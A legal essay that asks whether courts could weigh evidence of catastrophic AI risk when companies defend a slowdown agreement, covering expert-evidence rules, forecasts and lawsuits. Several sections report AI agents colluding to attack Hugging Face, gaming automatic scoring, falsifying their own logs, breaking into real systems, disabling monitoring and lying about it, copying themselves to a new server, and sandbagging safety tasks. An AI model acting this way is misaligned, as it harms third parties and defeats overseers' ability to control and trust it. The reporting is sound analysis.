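European judges allow authorities to act before the science is settled, under the precautionary principle. In 1998 the EU's governments, acting through the Council, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban. In 1999 an EU judge refused to suspend it while the case was pending. The judge could not rule out the risk, and if it materialised, doctors might lose drugs they needed.

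In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), the Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002). Under the rule quoted in the commentary *Precautionary Principle*, authorities can act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or of how serious it would be, but they cannot act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rests on conjecture nobody has scientifically verified. The court allowed the Council to depart from the advice of its own scientific committee because the Council had given reasons and had other scientific evidence.

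The first half of that rule would help AI companies, but to satisfy the second half they would need evidence like the studies of resistant bacteria that the Council had. The Hugging Face incident might be enough evidence for Amodei's botnet scenario, but it is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction.

The precautionary principle is addressed to public authorities. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats it as a limit on EU institutions' discretion when they regulate risks. Before *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance had held in *Hilti* that a private firm may not take products off the market because it considers them dangerous. Neither ruling stops a firm from offering scientific evidence under Article 101(3), but *Pfizer* does not relieve it of the burden of proof.

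### Who judged the risk?

In the cases about lead, benzene, nuclear sites and antibiotics, a public body had judged the risk, and the judges asked whether it had done so properly. Wright thought that deciding whether a risk is significant is partly a policy choice. He wanted the EPA to give adequate reasons for its predictions, but not the "'findings' of the sort familiar from the world of adjudication" that a judge in a competition trial has to make.

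A company with the burden of persuasion loses when equally convincing experts disagree. An agency that had acted on either expert's view would probably win, because its decision would have been reasonable.

If a public body brought the competition case, deference to its findings could count against the companies, as it did against the Indiana dentists and Illumina. If the FTC found that a slowdown did not reduce the risk of catastrophe, the companies would have to persuade an appeals court that the finding lacked substantial evidence. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to agencies on what a statute means, which weakens part of *Ethyl*, but they still defer on evidence of risk.

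Courts have good reasons to trust an agency more than a group of rivals. The EPA published its evidence on lead three times, changed its analysis in response to public comments, and held hearings in three cities. It also had no commercial interest in the outcome. The AI companies could publish their evidence and invite criticism too, but they would still profit if the agreement let them spend less on competing with each other. Wright's view that judging such a risk is partly a policy choice is another reason not to leave that judgment to the companies.

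Johnson found one case in which private firms argued about a remote disaster with no agency involved. In *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a railway wanted to stop a mine in the Kentucky mountains from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground above, because it feared a landslide onto a passing train. The two sides called about the same number of experts. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, partly because a landslide would have to happen at just the wrong time and place to kill anyone. The appeals court accepted that a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

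Nobody can take "at whatever odds" literally, since running trains at all puts lives at risk. The trial judge had also found that the ground would probably slip to some extent, so the railway had better evidence of its hazard than AI companies have of extinction. Still, the decision shows that an American court can protect people from an unlikely disaster when the only parties are businesses and the one that fears the disaster has to prove its case. But the railway asked a judge to order the protection, whereas AI companies that had already agreed among themselves to slow down would be asking a judge to excuse their agreement.

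## What evidence of catastrophic AI risk exists?

The Kentucky railway could send experts to examine the mountain, but nobody can examine an AI catastrophe before it happens. The evidence consists of experts' estimates, incidents in which AI agents have broken into other people's computers, and laboratory tests. The estimates give a probability of catastrophe but come with little explanation of how it would happen. The incidents show how AI systems can get out of control, but nobody knows how to derive a probability of catastrophe from them.

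### Surveys and forecasts

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high figures that raised the mean, so a judge who relied on it would start from a risk about three times as high as the median.

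The wording of the question also mattered. Other researchers in the survey estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that many of the estimates were not very firm.

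The Forecasting Research Institute had tried a more elaborate method the year before. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants tried to persuade each other, and the institute paid for accuracy and for good arguments. Because no one could be paid after human extinction, it rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting other participants' answers.

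AI experts and superforecasters ended far apart in their estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report a median of 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in outlook that had little to do with AI.

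Both exercises are old for this field. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has repeatedly questioned experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panelists updated their forecasts of how AI will affect society by 2040. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next round, in which they estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. They also forecast smaller harms, and those forecasts may be more useful to a court in the long run because people can check them within a few years.

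Even a careful panel's results can be reported misleadingly. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on an early round because it had presented panelists' predictions of other people's answers as their own forecasts. Lawyers who quote a survey therefore need to check what the respondents were asked.

The choice of respondents can strongly affect the results. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the 5% question. The average answer before the event began was 50.5%. People who attend such an event probably worry about AI extinction more than most, though the researchers also pointed to changes in the wording and to the rapid progress of AI since 2023.

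The highest-profile estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI models behave as their developers intend. In early September, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". But Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio, a British radio station. Hubinger's worry was superintelligence, which could arise if AI systems keep building smarter successors.

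These two statements are consistent, since one is about today's models and the other about the next ten years. A slowdown would hold back future models, so the plaintiffs would gain little by quoting the reassuring statement. The companies would still have to explain how a low risk now becomes a 10% risk within a decade. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, was just as worried that month but gave no figure. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

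The estimates are hard to compare because they are about different events and periods.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
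| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

Individual experts go further in both directions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. The paper's survey of 111 AI experts found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know least about such arguments. Learning about the arguments may make experts more worried, or experts who are already worried may simply read more about AI safety. Either way, a lawyer cross-examining an expert in machine learning could fairly ask whether the witness has studied catastrophic AI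 risk.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard all these figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, reasoning from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement, and that none of these methods works for extinction by AI.

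Narayanan and Kapoor's best comparison is with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI forecasters have no smaller extinctions to count and no theory that predicts how technology and governments will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts and found mostly speculation that anyone could have offered.

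A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, because it is weak evidence of skill at judging very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the event doesn't happen, the Brier score, a common measure that squares the error, penalizes the 1% forecast by only 0.0001 points. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million.

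They also suspect the figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also makes it safer to guess high, because there is no limit to the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

They were less convincing about whose figures to prefer. They wrote that if anyone's estimates deserved attention, it was the superforecasters', because experts on a subject tend to predict worse than trained forecasters. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by then. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But both groups had underestimated the progress of AI, the superforecasters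 by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On a test of competition mathematics, for example, the experts had given about a 21% chance to the score that AI reached, and the superforecasters about 9%.

This weakens the case for relying on the superforecasters' 0.38%, since people who did not expect AI to become so capable so soon may also have underestimated what it could do by 2100. It does not prove the experts right about extinction, because a person can expect very capable AI and still think that developers will keep it under control.

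Forecasts of AI's abilities have been more accurate over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared predictions for 2025 with the results and found that the median prediction was close on most tests. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were least accurate on a test of hacking skills, where the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low. Amodei's botnet scenario depends on those skills and is short-range, so a court could take forecasts about it more seriously than forecasts of extinction.

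One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is negligible either, so the two could hardly be sure of their claim that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. This is a good objection to their policy advice. Their answer is to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. In court, too, the companies would bear much of the burden, so the plaintiffs would benefit if neither side could prove how large the risk is.

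Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer that delays its own model because of Hubinger's estimate is making such a decision. Four developers that agree to delay all their models are also deciding for their customers, which is closer to the public policy that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended making society more resilient, which would be worthwhile whether the risk turned out to be large or small.

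Another reader pointed out that a probability of doom has to assume something about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, so the estimated risk would depend on whether one counted those efforts. With AI, even "no efforts" is hard to define, because developers try to make their models controllable as part of making a good product. This problem matters even more in a competition case, because a court needs to know the risk with the agreement and without it, and the estimates in the table give neither.

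The 2023 survey's closest question to that one was whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. Of the researchers who answered, about 35% preferred slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Many of those who saw a real chance of extinction evidently did not see slowing down as the remedy. Their views may have changed since, as AI has advanced enormously, but companies that relied on the 5% median would have to expect the other side to cite this result.

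### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack is a different kind of evidence because it actually happened, and investigators could read what the agents wrote while carrying it out. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI.

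In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents a series of hacking exercises. A design mistake made some of the exercises impossible, and many of the agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task.

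METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

Large-scale cooperation among AI agents against their developer's wishes has therefore already happened. But the agents were trying to get a passing score. METR's account doesn't show them trying to gain lasting power or to survive after the exercise, and the attack died down after many of their runs ended. A witness who used this incident as evidence of catastrophic risk would have to explain why more capable agents would pursue something more dangerous, or why pursuing a passing score could itself do enormous damage.

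The plaintiffs could also question the investigation. METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that it made some decisions about the text partly for fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

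Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller-scale cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside firm. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway because it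 assumed the exercise covered the company.

Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task. It found no cooperation between agents, no aims beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. The incidents were therefore less alarming in several respects than the Hugging Face attack, though the bad set-up doesn't fully explain them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in a test where it was deliberately given internet access.

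First explanations of such incidents can be wrong. In July, The Decoder relayed OpenAI's report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, but METR later found that the agents had focused more on the scoring. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Anthropic's own incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. Anthropic withdrew that view in September and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

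Such admissions are bad for sales, which makes them more believable. However, Anthropic also writes in its assessment that the incidents are one reason it supports a coordinated approach to pacing AI development, so the plaintiffs could call the assessment advocacy. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four cases independently, which should weaken this objection.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is the closest thing in the evidence to a measured reduction in risk. It suggests that developers can make their models safer when they work on a known fault, which supports the argument that extra time would be useful. But the plaintiffs would certainly point out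 that Anthropic made this improvement without any slowdown. Anthropic is also cautious about the result, because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

A court cannot work out from this evidence how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four, or one in 120 million. The incident rate depends almost entirely on which transcripts one counts, and it measures break-ins rather than disasters. Asteroid researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because they understand how size and frequency are related. Nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for each AI catastrophe, or whether break-ins lead to catastrophes at all.

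Longer lists of incidents have the same weakness. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reported that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents of lost control. Even if California proves all 80, they will show only that developers often lose control of their agents for a time. That makes a larger failure more plausible but doesn't establish how probable it is.

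### Tests and expert reviews

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. These tests have an advantage over incidents as evidence because developers can repeat them and compare one model with the next. The results can also be specific. For instance, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a simulated business and made excuses for it, although the model had earlier called price fixing unethical.

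The 2026 incidents show how much such tests can miss. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults, but its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has now added one and expects that other gaps remain.

A model can also get a reassuring result by underperforming on the test. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194*, a weekly commentary on AI, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. In some earlier experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. If models can recognise a test and adjust their answers, a reassuring system card is weaker evidence of safety than it looks,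 though a worrying one would be harder to dismiss.

The findings in system cards also don't show how likely an attack is, which is what a court would ask. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns novel weapons. As OSHA learned with benzene, it is not enough to show that nobody has ruled a danger out.

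The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Some contributors do not expect disaster, including Kapoor, one of the writers, and Narayanan, a senior adviser. This mix makes the report useful to a judge who distrusts both sides' witnesses, although it does not necessarily represent every contributor's views.

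The review divides loss of control into conditions that a court could examine separately. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and access to places where they could do serious damage. In laboratory experiments, models switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In one study, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to a new server. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded in February that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks and lost track of what they were doing.

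Later events have weakened that last reason. Some runs in Anthropic's incidents involved more than 30 hours of active work, and the Hugging Face attack lasted for days, with hundreds of agents dividing up the labour. The plaintiffs could still cite the review's general conclusion, and Hubinger's view in September that present models carry a low risk supports them. But they could not use an assessment from February to show what agents can do in December.

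Bengio and colleagues gave no probability of a catastrophe. They reported that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. They also found too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control, and noted a lack of detailed work on how one would unfold. A judge could not use their work to trace the steps from a break-in at Hugging Face to a worldwide disaster, with a probability for each step.

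## Would a court admit this evidence?

A judge in a slowdown case might never weigh most of this evidence, because American judges first decide what experts may tell the court. If the judge excludes the companies' experts, the companies will struggle to show that their agreement reduces any risk, even if the judge is worried about AI.

### The American test for experts

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule's drafters added the words "more likely than not" in December 2023 because they thought too many judges were leaving these questions to juries. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), a weedkiller case, the Ninth Circuit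 confirmed that judges should not presume expert testimony is admissible.

To judge reliability, courts start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the expert's theory or could, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A judge need not apply every factor, but an estimate of the chance of human extinction does badly on most of them because nobody can test it and it has no known error rate.

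The biggest obstacle is probably *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, had lung cancer and blamed it partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with huge doses of PCBs, and the mice developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, saying that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". The gap is much wider for an expert who reasons from the Hugging Face attack to a 10% chance of extinction.

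Economists have to pass the same test. In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick* (2000), boat builders complained about discounts that Brunswick gave to customers who bought most of their engines from it. Brunswick sold about 75% of the engines of that type. The builders' economist, Robert Hall of Stanford, used a textbook model of competition to calculate that Brunswick's share would have been 50% in a fair market. The jury awarded $44 million, which antitrust law automatically triples. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, overturned the verdict. Brunswick had reached 75% before the discounts began, and Hall's model did not account for events such as a rival's recall of a faulty engine. The judges did not object to the model as theory, but they called Hall's conclusions "mere speculation" because it did not fit this market.

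An expert for the AI companies could easily make Hall's mistake. To avoid it, the expert would have to compare the risk with and without the agreement, and leave out improvements that would have happened anyway, like those Anthropic made to its newer models without a slowdown. The subscribers' economist would have a similar problem, because a model can be late for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

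### Extinction in *Musk v. Altman*

The closest thing to a ruling on this kind of testimony came in Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which alleged that they had abandoned the nonprofit purpose for which Musk had given money. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had also tried *Epic*, presided over the trial in spring 2026. She sits in the same federal district court where the subscribers later filed *Buist v. Anthropic*.

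Musk's AI safety expert was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude him entirely. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed three of his four opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI anyway. It excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

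The dispute over that opinion was largely about numbers. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had found a 1 to 3 percent risk to humankind each year for ten years. (If the yearly risks are independent, that comes to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade.) The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the figures as his own.

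That concession hurt their case. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Experts may rely on hearsay to form an opinion if others in their field reasonably would, but they can't merely pass it on. Gonzalez Rogers held that Russell would merely be passing it on. She also applied Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

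Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the order barred only the numbers, but the judge answered that Russell could not discuss a catastrophe or extinction event at all, according to Piedmont Exedra. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that she told the lawyers this was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, though a federal court might hold one some day. Russell therefore told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and the "winner take all" race to build human-level AI, the Associated Press reported. Musk, who was not testifying as an expert, still said that in the worst case AI "kills us all", according to CTV News' *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial*. The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026), so the verdict did not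 depend on how dangerous AI is.

The ruling does not bind the judge in *Buist*, but its objection to borrowed probabilities would apply equally there. Its objection about prejudice would be weaker, because the size of the risk was a side issue in Musk's case but would be central for companies defending a slowdown. That objection would nearly disappear in a trial without a jury, where judges often admit doubtful expert evidence and decide afterwards how much weight to give it.

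In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, testify that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. She allowed the testimony because he had named four factors, such as Musk's share of the early funding, and explained how they led to the range. She left the jury to decide whether he had chosen them well. A safety researcher who openly works out a probability of extinction and defends it as his or her own might therefore do better than Russell. But the researcher would have no records comparable to the records of money and shares that Wazzan started with.

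### A survey author, a forecaster and a safety researcher

Suppose the AI companies call an author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers to testify that the median answer was 5%. American courts often admit surveys when the fact in dispute is what people think, such as whether shoppers confuse two brands. Here the court needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, and the survey would show only what researchers think. The author cannot explain or defend the reasoning behind 1,321 other people's answers, so a judge who followed the Musk ruling would probably refuse to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk. The author could more plausibly testify that many researchers take the danger seriously. That would help the companies if the court asked, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Wilk*, whether their concern was objectively reasonable.

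A forecaster with a scored record can offer a known error rate, which few other witnesses on AI risk can do, and some of the testimony could be admitted on that basis. Whether AI agents will build a very large botnet within twelve months resembles questions on which forecasters have been scored, and the forecaster could explain the reasoning and show how often similar forecasts came true. Forecasting extinction by 2100 is a different task, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, so the other side would compare the forecaster's short-range record to the mouse studies in *Joiner*. The forecaster should also expect to be asked whether the figure is a personal estimate or a group's average.

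The safety researcher would probably get the most evidence admitted. Other people can repeat a laboratory test, and an investigator who has read the transcripts can explain how roughly 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face and which controls failed. The researcher could also explain how a more capable swarm might do more damage, provided each step rests on something the tests or incidents have shown. The plaintiffs would look for weak points, such as METR's use of unreliable AI agents to read many of the transcripts, and might ask how often those agents were wrong. If the researcher gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would again be a gap between the data and the opinion, as in *Joiner*.

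The companies most need this witness to give an opinion about risk reduction. "Six more months would make us safer" is the kind of unsupported assertion that judges exclude. It would be better for the witness to name a fault in a model, describe the work that reduces it, report how much earlier work of that kind achieved, and explain why the developers could not do the work without the agreement. A court might well admit that opinion, although it would not show how much less likely a catastrophe becomes.

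The judge would then hear a lot about how things might go wrong, but possibly no probability from either side. An expert for the subscribers who put the risk at one in a million would face the same objections. The lack of a figure would hurt whichever side had the burden of persuasion at that step.

### The companies' own words

A party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party. For a company, this includes statements employees make, while they work there, about matters within their jobs. Such statements do not have to pass Rule 702 either, so an opponent could use a chief executive's guess at the probability of extinction against the company even if a judge would never let an expert give the same figure.

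The subscribers could therefore quote Amodei's essay against Anthropic and Altman's reply against OpenAI. To use Amodei's words against OpenAI as a co-conspirator's statement, they would first have to persuade the judge that a conspiracy more likely than not existed and that the statement furthered it. The statement alone would not be enough to prove this. They might avoid this requirement by arguing that the essay was an offer and the replies were acceptances. The words would then matter because the executives said them, whether or not they were true, so the hearsay rule would not apply.

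They could also quote Evan Hubinger's remark that current models pose a low risk, since studying such risks is Hubinger's job at Anthropic. If the remark came from the same statement as the estimate of over 10%, Anthropic could argue that fairness requires the judge to admit both. Jacob Coxon's accusations are different because Coxon had already left the company. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's posts about leaving.

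The rule helps only Anthropic's opponents. If Anthropic offers Amodei's essay to prove that AI is dangerous, the essay is hearsay. Anthropic could offer it to show that Amodei sincerely believed in the danger, but sincerity alone was not a sufficient defence for the doctors in *Wilk*. Amodei could testify in person, but non-expert witnesses may not give opinions that depend on technical knowledge. If Anthropic presented him as an expert, he would have to meet Rule 702, and the subscribers would question him about how much money the company would save by racing less.

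Routine records have a better chance, because American courts admit many records that a business makes as a regular part of its work, possibly including logs of tests and incidents. Courts are more suspicious of reports that a company writes with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its own employee's account of a crash, because the railway's business was running trains and such reports were mainly useful in lawsuits. Anthropic would have to explain why its published assessment of the 2026 incidents, which also supports pacing, is more like a routine log than the railway's report.

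In its motion against Russell, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, although Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If OpenAI defends a slowdown with a similar witness, the subscribers will surely quote the motion. OpenAI could reply that it was objecting to the lack of support for Russell's numbers, but it would then need better support for its own numbers.

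### A lawsuit built on the warnings

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that they want an order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name covers unlawful and unfair business practices in general, and they say the companies are creating a public nuisance. No ruling had been reported by early December.

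The lead plaintiff, a nonprofit called the Irreplaceable Education Fund, opens its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with the Hugging Face attack. The complaint then quotes the companies' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also cites a document that Anthropic filed for its planned share sale two days before the complaint, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

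California has its own rules of evidence, and its courts also let a plaintiff use a company's statements against it, but an employee's words generally count only if the company authorised that person to speak for it. Chief executives easily qualify, but a researcher posting personal views might not. The main obstacle for the nonprofits' own experts is *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company's expert estimated that it could have earned between $200 million and over $1 billion if the university had not mishandled a study of its product. The state's highest court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded the estimate as speculation.

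Amodei's 25% would not be good evidence even if a court admitted it. He has not defined "really, really badly", and nobody knows how he arrived at the figure. But the nonprofits could get it admitted more easily than Anthropic could when defending itself against the subscribers.

All four companies in the subscribers' suit are also defendants in this one. They have every reason to call the danger speculative when answering the nonprofits, but if they defend an agreement on safety grounds in the subscribers' suit, they have to argue that the danger is real. They could consistently say that a danger is serious enough to justify pacing but too uncertain to justify a court-ordered halt. Their lawyers will still need to consider how each brief would read to the judge in the other suit.

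In September, Florida asked the judge in its own suit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. Judges often apply the rules of evidence less strictly to requests for temporary orders, so the first judicial finding on catastrophic AI risk may come from a hearing on such a request rather than from a full trial.

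### Europe and Britain

The EU courts follow the principle of free evaluation of evidence and have no Rule 702. They mainly consider how reliable a piece of evidence is. In *Dalmine v Commission*, a steel-pipe cartel case that ended in 2007, they accepted a document from an informant whom the Commission would not name, although its unknown origin could reduce its weight. AI companies seeking an exemption could therefore submit the survey, the forecasts and Amodei's essay together. The companies would still have to provide convincing arguments and evidence, and a median estimate without reasons might not be enough.

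EU judges also consider who wrote a document, when, and for whom. They tend to trust statements that go against the author's interests, so here too the companies' best evidence would be documents that were bad for sales. National courts in the EU apply their own rules of evidence.

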